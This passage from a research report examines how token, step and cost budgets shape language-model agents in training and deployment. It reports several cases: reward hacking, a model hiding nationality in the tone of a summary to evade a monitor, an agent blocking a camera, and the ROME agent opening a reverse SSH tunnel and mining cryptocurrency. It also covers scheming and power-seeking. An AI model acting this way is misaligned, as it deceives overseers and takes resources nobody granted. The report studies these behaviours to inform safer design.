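- ((*L*max − *L*cache) − *n*)/*L*cache if *n* is between *L*max − *L*cache and *L*max,
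- −1 if *n* > *L*max.

*L*max is 20,480 tokens and *L*cache is 4,096, so the deduction begins at 16,384 tokens. Before the deduction, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A correct answer scores 0.5 at 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, and 0 at 20,480, which is still better than a short wrong answer. Adding the penalty to a system that already used filtering and one other change raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. In the *VL Norm* comparison, the penalty produced the shortest answers and no gain, which the paper attributes to less exploration.

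This penalty can reward giving up. If the model can't solve a problem, a quick guess scores −1 and a long failed attempt up to −2. (*DAPO* discards groups in which every answer is wrong, so the incentive operates only on problems that the model sometimes solves.) Giving up saves tokens on a hopeless problem, but models are poor judges of how much work remains, and some of the problems they abandon will be ones they could have solved. *FrogNano* avoids this by penalising length only in runs that succeed. A completed solution that takes *n* tokens, with *N* of them free, earns

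1 if *n* ≤ *N*, and 1 − α·ln(*n*/*N*) if *n* > *N*,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This formula has its own flaw if α is large. With α at 0.5, a completed solution longer than about 2.7*N* would score less than the half point for a solution that hits a limit, and the agent would do better not to submit it.

Penalties that compare answers with one another can be worse. *PACE* (2026) tested a penalty based on how far an answer's length is above or below the average for the same question. Answers became much shorter, and training accuracy collapsed after about 150 updates. This kind of penalty keeps favouring shorter answers, because about half of the answers are always longer than average, however short they have all become.

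Combining a penalty with group-relative training can even discourage correct answers and encourage wrong ones. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that a correct answer can get a negative advantage because it is long, and a wrong one a positive advantage because others in its group were too long. In the tight-cap example, suppose that truncated runs score −1, other failures score 0, and only one of the four shortcuts passes. The mean is then −0.125, and each of the three failed shortcuts has an advantage of +0.16, so training would make them more likely. The paper limits the advantages so that correct answers always get a positive one and wrong answers never do.

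These terms are all added to a reward that was supposed to measure success. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each added term gives the model something new to exploit.

### A visible budget that changes from run to run

The methods so far use one fixed limit, which the model may not be able to see. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) applied the first of Pardo and colleagues' remedies to language-model agents. They told the agent its total budget at the start and the remaining budget after every step, and they varied the total between episodes. The agents learned to act on the budget as they worked, whereas Lin and colleagues had trained models to forecast their needs from a recorded run.

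The agents were two sizes of Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the training was in AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps, such as a music player or a payment service. The researchers trained three versions of the model there, with budgets in steps, tool calls and tokens respectively. They trained a fourth in BabyAI, a text-based grid world, with a budget in turns. Each episode had one of six budgets, chosen at random. For the larger model in AppWorld, these ranged from 10 to 29 steps. Each group had eight runs of the same task with the same budget, and a run's advantage was its reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

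Lamb and colleagues compared ten rewards that depend on the budget and one that depends only on success or failure. In the table, *R* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *c* is the amount spent divided by the budget. (*x*)₊ means *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e^−*x*), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The coefficient Λ changes during training. The middle columns, calculated from the formulas, give the reward for a run that spends one and a half times its budget. The last column gives the average gap, in percentage points, between a method's success rate within the budget and the best method's at the same budget.

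| Name | Reward | Success at 1.5 × budget | Failure at 1.5 × budget | Gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | *R* − ½·min(1, (*c* − 1)₊), minus Λ if over budget | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.9 |
| Gate | *R* within budget, 0 over it | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | *R* − min(1, *c*/2) | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | *R* + 1 − 2σ(2(*c* − 1)₊) | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid | *R* − σ(2(*c* − 1)) | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.3 |
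| Exp-Mag | *R*·e^(−2(*c* − 1)₊) | 0.37 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Gate-Neg | *R* within budget, −1 over it | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Rate | *R*, minus Λ if over budget | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.5 |
| Trunc | *R*, with the run stopped at the budget | – | – | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | *R* − ½·min(1, (*c* − 1)₊) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.0 |

Lamb and colleagues took Gate-Neg from the method used in training Kimi K3, and Linear-Cost from the one used for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Linear-Mag is *DAPO*'s penalty, rescaled to begin at the budget and reach its maximum at twice the budget.

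Telling an untrained agent its budget was not enough. With 36 steps, the larger model succeeded within the budget on 37% of AppWorld tasks and the smaller one on 19%. With token budgets, the larger model stayed within them in fewer than half of its runs. Training on plain success helped, but the agents still often overspent, and the better budget-dependent rewards improved both success within the budget and compliance. (Compliance here is the share of runs that end within the budget when no software enforces it.)

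Gate did better than Trunc, although neither rewards work beyond the budget. Gate lets a run continue past the budget and then scores it zero, so the training update can penalize the late steps if another run in the group succeeded within the budget. Trunc stops the run at the budget, which uses less compute, but the agent never takes those late steps and so can't learn to avoid them.

Dual and Rate both set a separate penalty Λ for each budget. The penalty rises when more than 5% of runs at that budget exceed it and falls when fewer do. Rate has no other penalty, so it gives no training signal about budget use when all eight runs in a group go over, because subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the differences unchanged. Dual has a second term that still distinguishes small overruns from large ones. Linear-Mag's weak result is probably due to its small penalty, since a successful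 run that exceeds its budget by 50% keeps three-quarters of its reward.

The ranking is somewhat uncertain because the researchers trained most methods only once in each setting. When they repeated Linear-Mag's training twice, its success rate at medium budgets varied by about ten percentage points. It still generally trailed Sigmoid-Gate at those budgets, but the small gaps among the top few methods could easily be due to chance.

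### Budgets the agents had not seen in training

The larger model was trained with budgets of 10 to 29 steps and tested with budgets from 4 to 36. The better methods still outperformed both the untrained model and training on plain success at budgets that fell between the training values or outside their range. The token tests covered only budgets within the training range, and the BabyAI tests used only the training budgets themselves.

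The skill also carried over to other tasks. On a harder set of 417 AppWorld tasks, which included unfamiliar apps, the larger model's success kept rising as the step budget grew past the largest it had trained on. Without further training, the agents beat the two baselines at budgets of 2 to 14 steps on ASTRA, a benchmark of 3,116 scenarios involving email, calendars and messages. ASTRA's tools were new to the agents, but the researchers adapted its interface to match AppWorld's, which made the transfer easier.

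Among other things, the agents learned to make more tool calls in each step. With 10 steps, the larger model made about 1.9 calls per step under three of the better rewards, compared with about one after training on plain success. With 32 steps, it made 1.5 to 1.6. The prompt had advised agents to combine calls, and the experiments don't separate the effect of that advice from the effect of the reward.

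Combining calls saves steps, but the agent sees no results until all of them have run. The AppWorld instructions tell agents to write small pieces of code and make sure everything works before an irreversible change, but the note on the step budget tells them to batch calls. In one training run, with two of 15 steps left, an agent reasoned that "I can batch multiple delete calls in one step", and did so. Batching them may have been safe, since the calls didn't depend on one another. But Lamb and colleagues measured success and compliance, and did not report whether agents with small budgets checked their work less often.

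### What compliance costs

An agent that keeps to its budget doesn't necessarily succeed more often within it. Gate-Neg generally gave the best compliance, but its success rate within the budget was on average six points below the best method's, about twice Gate's shortfall. Gate-Neg scores a success that exceeds the budget at −1 and a failure within the budget at 0, so an agent near its limit does better to stop than to risk one more step. Gate scores those two outcomes the same. Sigmoid-Gate had the highest success rate more often than any other method, but at only about a fifth of the budgets tested.

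When the researchers removed the cut-off and counted every success, agents that spent more generally solved more tasks. Some of the gain in compliance therefore means losing tasks that the agent could have finished late. No reward produced perfect compliance, and Lamb and colleagues advise anyone with a strict budget to enforce it with a cut-off as well.

Penalising budget use from the first step can also favour shortcuts when the limit alone doesn't. Suppose that careful work always passes and uses 90% of the budget, while a shortcut uses 30% and passes three times in four. Under Gate, careful work earns 1 on average and the shortcut 0.75. Under Linear-Cost, careful work earns 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 and the shortcut 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. A reward like this can discourage testing even when the agent has enough budget for it.

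### Do limits in training teach agents to cheat?

The eight-run example shows that a tight cap could teach shortcuts, whether honest or dishonest, because the reward depends only on whether the tests pass. Evidence supports several steps in this argument. Models shorten their work to fit a limit, agents in simple environments take more risks as a visible clock runs down, and coding agents find ways to cheat during training. Habits learned under one set of budgets can also appear under others, as they did on ASTRA.

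No published experiment appears to test these links together by varying the cap during training and measuring how much reward hacking results, although one may exist. Lamb and colleagues came close by varying both the budget and the reward, but they used the benchmarks' own scoring and didn't look for cheating it might have missed. *Agent Lightning v1.0* describes an agent that searched the version history for the solution, but includes no comparison with looser limits.

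The closest evidence comes from models that had already been trained. *SpecBench* (2026) measured reward hacking by coding agents on programs of different sizes. The largest "reward hacking gap" was 21 percentage points on tasks that need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks that need more than 25,000. Near the upper end of the distribution, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Larger programs use up more of any fixed budget, so running short of budget could be part of the reason. The paper instead attributes the growth to the larger number of parts that have to work together, but it didn't vary the budget to separate the two explanations.

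The effect could also run the other way. A longer cap gives an agent more time to finish honest work, but also more time to find the official solution in the version history. If careful work already fits within the cap, raising it further can't help the careful runs and may help the dishonest ones. The result probably depends on which of the two the extra steps make easier, and that will differ from task to task. The stakes go beyond the coding tasks themselves, because the survey on modular reinforcement learning cites evidence that models which learn to exploit rewards in training may go on to worse behaviour, including sabotage. (The next section considers whether limits also teach models to hide their reasoning or to seek more resources.)

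## Does limiting an agent's resources make it safer?

Limiting an agent's resources reduces what it can do in one run, but doesn't reliably change what it tries to do. Some arguments that limits make agents safe depend on a penalty in the training reward or on the agent having a short-term goal, and capping a run provides neither. The main counterargument is that an agent short of compute or time has a reason to get more.

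| | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the run | How much the agent can do before the software stops it | The run ends after 30 steps |
| Cost in the reward | Which behaviour training reinforces | Training deducts 0.01 for every step |
| Short horizon in the goal | How much later results matter to the agent | The agent cares only about the result of its next step |

An agent can have any one of these without the others. An agent capped at 30 steps may still care about what happens next year, and it can leave notes for later runs, as agents did in AISI's test. An agent that cares only about its next step could run for 10,000 steps without preparing for later ones.

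### Bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that highly capable AI need not be an agent with open-ended goals. It could instead be a collection of services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. His main example is a translation system, which may need to know a great deal about history, psychology and chemistry, but whose task ends when it has translated the text.

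Drexler was answering the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Drexler accepts this for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but he argues that for a bounded task, such long-term subgoals bring no net benefit and waste resources. He adds that developers want systems that are cheap to train and run, so optimisation will tend to remove any activity that doesn't serve the task.

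A task with a narrow subject is still unbounded unless its time and resources are also limited. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's remark that turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess.

Drexler's argument covers only harmful activity that doesn't help with the task. In the Hugging Face incident, each agent had a narrow task, and most of those that joined the attack did so to try to pass. Drexler could reply that agents with days to spare did not have the tight bounds he had in mind. Tighter bounds would have left them less time, but their tasks would still have been impossible.

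Pressure for efficiency can also remove activity that people want. It may leave an agent no time to run tests, just as it leaves no time for thinking unrelated to the task. In the last section's example, where the reward penalised budget use from the first step, the careless shortcut scored higher than careful work because it used less of the budget.

Drexler also argues that a system can't use information or resources it can't reach, whatever its internal workings. An agent on a machine with no network connection can't attack a company over the internet, even if it would like to. This limit applies to the run and works only as long as the boundary holds. Drexler doesn't claim that any of these measures is sufficient. He warns that a system with internet access, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts, might profit by crashing a power grid.

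### Short horizons and power

An agent that cares little about the future should have less use for power, because most of the benefits of power come later. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, where the value of a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*. A reward ten steps away keeps about a thousandth of its value at γ = 0.5 and about 90% at γ = 0.99.

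They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R*(*s*) is the reward in the state itself, *V** is the largest total discounted reward the agent can obtain starting there, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. A state is powerful if an agent there could do well at many different goals. The factor in front adjusts for the fact that totals grow as the agent looks further ahead.

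One of the paper's examples has three positions. In the dead end, which resembles being shut down, the agent can never leave. In the left position, it can stay or visit one neighbouring state, but it has to come straight back. In the right position, it can stay, or move to a neighbouring state and remain there. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 in the dead end, (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) in the left position and 2/3 in the right position. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how much more total reward an agent can expect in the left and right positions than in the dead end.

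| Discount rate γ | Gain over the dead end, left | Gain over the dead end, right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| 0.9 | 15.8% | 30.0% |
| 0.99 | 16.6% | 33.0% |

A short-sighted agent gains little from having options, and almost nothing from the additional option on the right, while a far-sighted agent gains twice as much on the right as on the left. At γ = 0, an agent choosing between the two sides considers only the reward in the next state. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, it is equally likely to prefer either side.

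The advantage of escaping the dead end shrinks as the horizon shortens, but it disappears only when γ reaches 0. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that short-sighted agents might tend to accumulate short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power. A coding agent that cares only about the next few steps has no use for a bank account, but it might still take a faster processor from another user to finish its tests.

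These results cover agents that act optimally for a given reward function. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend them to agents that learn their behaviour in training, such as language models. The horizon in these results is how far into the future the agent's goal extends, and a cap on steps shortens it only for an agent that cares about nothing after its run. A resource that becomes useful only after 100 steps is no help to such an agent in a run of 30, but an agent that cares about later runs may find it well worth having.

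### Training for the next step only

Developers can't set a language model's goals directly, but they can choose how far ahead training looks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces a step if it leads to reward at any later point in the run. MONA reinforces step *i* only for

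*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ(immediate) + *r*ᵢ(approval),

where the approval term is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer. It gets no credit for a step that pays off later in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

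In the first, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and then for code that passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. It earned more measured reward than under MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

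In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made the loan decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the original applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

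The third setting was a grid with two boxes, where an agent scored 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the run when it saw a box go in, but the agent could score with both boxes by using one to block the camera. A simple planning algorithm that looked one step ahead, guided by approval, pushed in one box as intended. The further ahead the agent planned, the more likely it was to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but even with very noisy approval, it performed well at some planning horizons without blocking the camera.

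This third setting also subtracted 0.01 points from the reward for each step, but far-sighted agents still blocked the camera. The second box is worth 1 point, so blocking the camera increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps (ignoring any discounting). If it took ten extra steps, the penalty would have to exceed 0.1 points per step to deter it, and an honest solution that took ten steps would then earn no net reward. Shortening the horizon removed the incentive to block the camera while keeping honest solutions worthwhile.

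None of the three comparisons limited the run more tightly for MONA than for ordinary training, so they are evidence for short horizons in training but provide little evidence about caps. Looking only one step ahead was also not enough by itself. In a variant of the loan task, approval was based on the result after a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The model then learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, not on the final result.

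MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as hard-coding the expected test answers. An agent can fit a complicated scheme into one long step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. The method may also reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model could still act on long-term aims it acquired elsewhere in its training.

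### The speed argument against scheming

One particular worry about such long-term aims is scheming, in which a model wants something beyond the current training episode and behaves well in training so that it can pursue it later. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out an argument that penalising computation would disfavour scheming. Before starting on a task, a schemer has to reason from its long-term aim to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and work out what doing well requires, whereas a model that simply wants to do the task can skip this reasoning. Carlsmith calls the schemer's additional computation a "speed cost".

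A schemer's extra reasoning could count against it in training in two ways. It might lower the schemer's reward, for instance through a length penalty or by leaving less room for the task. Or training might favour faster ways of computing an answer even when the reward is the same. A developer can set a length penalty, but has much less control over any such built-in bias. Other writers weigh speed against simplicity, because they think schemers may have simpler goals but need more reasoning. Carlsmith isn't sure that this is the right way to divide the question.

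However, the penalty for a schemer's extra reasoning may be tiny. Suppose an agent has a budget of 20,000 tokens and a schemer spends 50 of them reminding itself to behave. The Linear-Cost reward from the last section deducts half the share of the budget used, so those 50 tokens would lower the reward by 0.00125 points. If runs succeed half the time, chance alone makes rewards vary with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Reliably detecting such a small difference would take about 2.5 million runs with the reminder and as many without it. Training averages over many updates, so even a small penalty discourages scheming, but a schemer is also motivated to score well. An improvement of 0.13 percentage points in its success rate would cancel the penalty. *DAPO*'s method would not penalise those 50 tokens at all if the run ended before the penalty zone.

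A token penalty also fails to discourage scheming that the model doesn't write down. A model does much of its computation inside the network while producing each token, and the penalty per token is the same whatever that computation was about. The penalty therefore works best against models that need to write out their plans in order to scheme, which are also the schemers a monitor is most likely to catch.

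Capping the length of a run is even less effective against scheming. A cap rules out scheming only if honest work uses nearly all of the budget, so that spending even 50 more tokens on scheming would make the run fail. But then honest runs that go slightly long would fail too. Shortening the agent's horizon is a more direct remedy, because an agent with no goals beyond the current episode has no reason to scheme, but developers have no sure way to confirm that a trained model's goals are limited in this way.

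### Why scarcity gives a reason to get more

Compute, time and money are useful for almost any goal, and an agent that runs short of them has a reason to look for more. Turner and colleagues credit Omohundro (2008), among others, with the hypothesis that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power to pursue their goals. They also cite Minsky's thought experiment, in which an agent that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the planet into computing hardware to do it.

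The size of the incentive depends on the task. Let *S*(*b*) be the agent's chance of success with budget *b*. If it can get an additional amount Δ at a cost *k*, which includes the effort and the risk of being caught, doing so is worthwhile when

*S*(*b* + Δ) − *S*(*b*) > *k*.

In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, a larger budget helped a great deal on the mathematics problems of FrontierMath but hardly at all on the medical conversations of HealthBench. An agent that knew how much it would benefit from more tokens would have a reason to seek them on FrontierMath and almost none on HealthBench. A larger budget can therefore reduce the incentive to seek more, once the agent has enough for its task. An agent whose goal has no natural end, such as making as much money as possible, would still have that incentive however large its budget.

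An agent also needs resources to get more resources. OpenAI's persistent model, for example, needed an hour to find the weakness in its sandbox. A smaller budget gives an agent more reason to get around the limit but leaves it less able to do so. The riskiest budget may therefore be one that is too small for the task but large enough for the agent to find a way around the limit. Experiments would have to test this prediction.

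An agent that has a reason to get more resources won't necessarily try to. The AI Scientist sometimes tried to extend its own time limit, but in an experiment covered in the next section, no agent used a tool for requesting more budget. Whether an agent tries probably depends on whether it notices the shortage, sees a way to relieve it, and regards the limit as a rule or an obstacle.

### What happened with ROME

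In March 2026, news outlets reported an apparent case of an agent acquiring resources. ROME is a coding agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), it tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation during training and set off internal security alarms. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to "convergent instrumental goals".

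In *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, the team reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. These included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder. The violations recurred irregularly across multiple runs, so the team compared their times with the training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs contained the commands responsible. In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network that lets an outside machine in past the firewall. It had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining.

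In its account of the incident, the team mentions no budget, deadline or shortage. It says that nobody had asked for these actions and that the tasks didn't require them. It calls them "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but doesn't explain what they were instrumental to or quote any of the agent's reasoning. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, writes that the agent had apparently determined that more compute and money would help it complete its tasks, but the team doesn't say this.

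Mining would have been an indirect way to relieve a shortage of compute, because it ties up processors to earn money that the agent would then have had to spend on more processors before its task ended. The account describes no such purchase. The training reward doesn't explain the mining either, since the method described in the paper gives a reward only when a run passes all its unit tests. Mining could still have been reinforced by accident, because that method gives some credit to every part of a successful run, including parts that didn't contribute to the success.

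The case is good evidence that agents in training can take resources nobody gave them, but it isn't evidence that scarcity caused this. Because the agent's aim is still unknown, the case supports instrumental convergence only weakly.

A token budget or length penalty would not have hindered the agent much, because a few short commands can start a mining program that runs for hours. Blocking outside connections and withholding spare graphics processors would have stopped the mining directly, and Drexler recommends this kind of boundary. The team instead built training tasks with hidden security traps and trained the model on examples that avoided them.

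### Shorter reasoning and what a monitor can read

People who monitor agents often rely on the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. This works only if a reader can follow the reasoning and if it is faithful, meaning it reflects the considerations that actually led to the decision. A length penalty could make the reasoning both harder to follow and less faithful.

The penalties make reasoning shorter, as the 2025 and 2026 experiments in the last section showed. Developers also shorten reasoning through their choice of training examples. ROME's team left out examples with verbose or redundant reasoning because it found that such examples made the model less efficient and worse at using tools. These findings are about length and performance, and don't establish whether the remaining text is less faithful.

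A length penalty should remove explanations of simple misconduct first. Suppose an agent disables a failing test and writes 40 tokens explaining why. In the range where *DAPO*'s penalty applies, those tokens lower the reward by about 0.01 points. If the agent can disable the test equally well without the explanation, training favours leaving it out. The penalty has less effect on reasoning that the agent needs in order to succeed, because dropping it would lower the reward by more than the penalty avoided. A complicated scheme that the model can't carry out without writing down its reasoning should therefore stay visible for longer.

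Step budgets may also make agents harder to oversee. Lamb and colleagues' agents learned to combine tool calls when steps were scarce. If the agent reasons once per step, a monitor then gets one passage of reasoning for several actions and has fewer chances to intervene between them.

Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment is the clearest example here of a model hiding what drove its decision, and it involved no length penalty. Even the penalty for mentioning nationality mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone of the summary. The researchers think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before training. Rewarding the final decision was enough to make the hidden signal useful.

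Limiting the length of the summary would have been a poor defence, because the model only had to pass on whether to accept or reject the applicant. That is one bit of information, which a single favourable or sceptical word can convey. MONA eliminated the signal by no longer rewarding the model for sending it.

One advantage of shorter records for monitoring is that someone can read them in full. The Hugging Face transcripts were too long for that. Capping the run shortens the record and, unlike a length penalty, doesn't penalize the agent for explaining itself.

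## How should a budget be set, shown and enforced?

A sound design gives the agent a visible target and a higher hard limit that it can't change, so that it has room to save its work and report what is unfinished after reaching the target. Showing the target helps some agents but not others, so developers can't rely on it alone. Someone other than the working agent should decide whether to extend the budget, and the agent needs an acceptable way to stop before the task is done.

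### Which resource to limit

The hard limit should cap the resource the operator most needs to conserve, usually money or time. The target shown to the agent should count something the agent can control. An agent can decide to make three more searches, but it can't easily tell how many tokens the next page will add. Liu and colleagues budgeted tool calls partly because setting an accurate token budget in advance is often impractical for a task with many steps.

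A run usually needs more than one limit. In an example from UK AISI's guide to Inspect, its testing software, a run has 15 minutes and each command has three, so one hanging command can't use up the run. Inspect can also weight tokens by type, for example by counting a tenth of the input plus all of the output. If an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its context per step and writes 300 of them itself, this weighting would make a budget of 500,000 tokens last until the 69th step instead of the 22nd. Counting only output would make it last about 1,670 steps.

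Agents that start other agents need a common limit. Docker's software for running agents, described in its guide *Budget*, makes all the agents in a run share one budget. If each had its own $0.50, a run with 20 agents could spend $10. *Concordat* (2026) describes another agent framework, which splits the budget by deducting whatever a parent agent gives a child from the parent's own allowance. One wasteful agent can use up a shared budget and leave too little for the rest. If the budget is split, the other agents can't use what one leaves unused unless the software returns it.

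Accounting errors can make either method fail. An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by allocating a negative budget to a child. Docker's cost cap ignores models with unknown prices, and its counters reset to zero if the server restarts.

Monitoring needs its own budget. Inspect doesn't count model calls made by a monitor, or by a model that approves tool calls, against the agent's budget. If it did, closer checking would leave the agent fewer tokens for its task, and an agent that used up its tokens would also stop its monitor from running.

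### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic launched task budgets in public beta with Claude Opus 4.7. A developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens, and the model receives a running countdown as it works. The budget covers the model's thinking, tool calls, tool results and text. Each token counts once, even though the developer's software resends the whole history with every request.

Anthropic's documentation gives the example of an agent that audits a code repository for security problems with a budget of 100,000 tokens.

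| Request | What counts | Tokens counted | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking and a command that lists dependencies | 5,000 | about 95,000 |
| 2 | The command's output (2,800), then thinking and a second command (4,000) | 6,800 | about 88,200 |
| 3 | The second command's output (1,200), then the final report (6,000) | 7,200 | about 81,000 |

The countdown falls by 19,000 tokens, while the three requests send a total of about 20,800 input tokens. The two figures are close only because the run is short.

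A new user message starts a fresh budget, even if it only tells the agent to continue, so a script that replies this way to every stop removes any total limit. If the developer's own code compacts the history, it must pass on the remaining budget, or the countdown returns to the full total. Changing the budget during a run invalidates the cached prompt, which makes the next request more expensive.

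Anthropic advises developers to choose a budget's size by running a representative sample of tasks without a budget and starting from the 99th percentile of token use, the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds. Estimating this percentile takes a large sample, because there is a 37% chance that none of 100 tasks reaches it, and a 5% chance with 300 tasks. Measured use also includes runs that got stuck, so a high percentile may reflect tokens used while stuck as well as tokens the tasks needed. Separate samples for short and long tasks would help, since a limit that suits short tasks can cut off long ones.

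### Why a hard limit is still needed

A task budget is advisory, so Claude may exceed it when stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. Anthropic therefore recommends a second setting that cuts the model off when its output for a request reaches a fixed limit.

A per-request token cap doesn't limit the whole task. Anthropic's sample code combines a task budget of 64,000 tokens with a cap of 128,000 per request, so a single request could use twice the task's budget, and 50 requests could produce 6.4 million tokens. A developer who needs a firm total has to count tokens across requests and end the loop.

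Inspect enforces limits at three levels.

| Limit | What it covers | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Sample limit | One attempt at one test task | The attempt ends, and Inspect scores whatever output exists, nearly always as incorrect |
| Scoped limit | Any block of the developer's code | The block stops with an error, which the developer's code can catch and handle |
| Agent limit | One agent within a larger program | The attempt ends, the calling code receives the agent's work so far with the error, or the calling model receives a message and carries on |

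What happens when an agent reaches its limit depends on how the developer runs it. If a main agent uses a helper agent as a tool, the main agent learns that the helper has reached its limit and can try something else. The helper's tokens count towards both its own token limit and the main agent's.

Scoring a truncated attempt as incorrect makes sense when a test measures what an agent achieves within a given budget. An operator also needs to know whether the agent was wrong or ran out of budget. Docker's software records a budget stop separately from completion and error, along with the name of the limit and the amount used.

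An agent can exceed Docker's hard limits, as it can Inspect's token limit, because the software checks them only between turns. Concordat caps the next response at the number of tokens remaining, which stops the output from exceeding the limit but may cut off the agent's last message.

### Does showing the budget help?

Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports the clearest negative result. It concludes that control over spending belongs outside the agent, but Ramp has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells spending controls to companies. Its 2026 experiments gave a coding agent, mainly GPT-5.4, a budget of 50,000 tokens for each SWE-bench Verified task. The prompt included a meter of tokens used and remaining, and a warning that work would fail if the budget ran out.

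In over 14,000 messages from several model families, the agents never mentioned the budget. They could have taken it into account without mentioning it, but success rates, spending and the number of turns didn't change meaningfully either. Ramp then told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, with no visible effect. It also added a tool for requesting more budget, which agents never used in over 5,000 turns. Many of those turns probably came early in a run, when there was no reason to ask. The number of runs that hit the limit without a request would be more informative, but Ramp doesn't report it.

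These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose budget tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points for three models on three sets of search questions. The tracker helped even without the planning method that the team added later, although Ramp cites their paper as evidence that visible budgets work only together with external tracking and planning systems. On BrowseComp, an agent with the tracker and a budget of 10 calls per tool was as accurate as an agent with no tracker and a budget of 100, at 31% lower cost.

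Several differences could explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues counted tool calls, which an agent can plan more easily than tokens. Their tracker came with advice on what to do at each level, whereas Ramp's meter gave a number and a threat. The tasks also differed (search questions versus coding), as did the models. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time.

Training is probably another factor. Ramp suggests that agents ignore the meter because their training never rewarded them for saving tokens. Lamb and colleagues found some support for this. Agents trained with the budget in the prompt but rewarded only for success spent about the same amount whatever budget they saw. When the reward also depended on the budget, their use of steps and tokens generally rose and fell with the stated amount. Anthropic supports task budgets on Claude Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet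 5, which also suggests that the ability varies by model. A developer should therefore test whether a particular model responds to a meter before relying on it.

The wording of the budget meter may matter too. In Jiang and Tang's tests, keeping urgent language and failing tools away from an agent's planner clearly improved rule-following in only one of three models. Showing a plain count, without threats of failure, takes no extra effort and avoids adding pressure.

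### Letting software divide the budget

Budget-aware search methods don't depend on the model to respond to a meter. Software decides at each point whether to explore further or answer.

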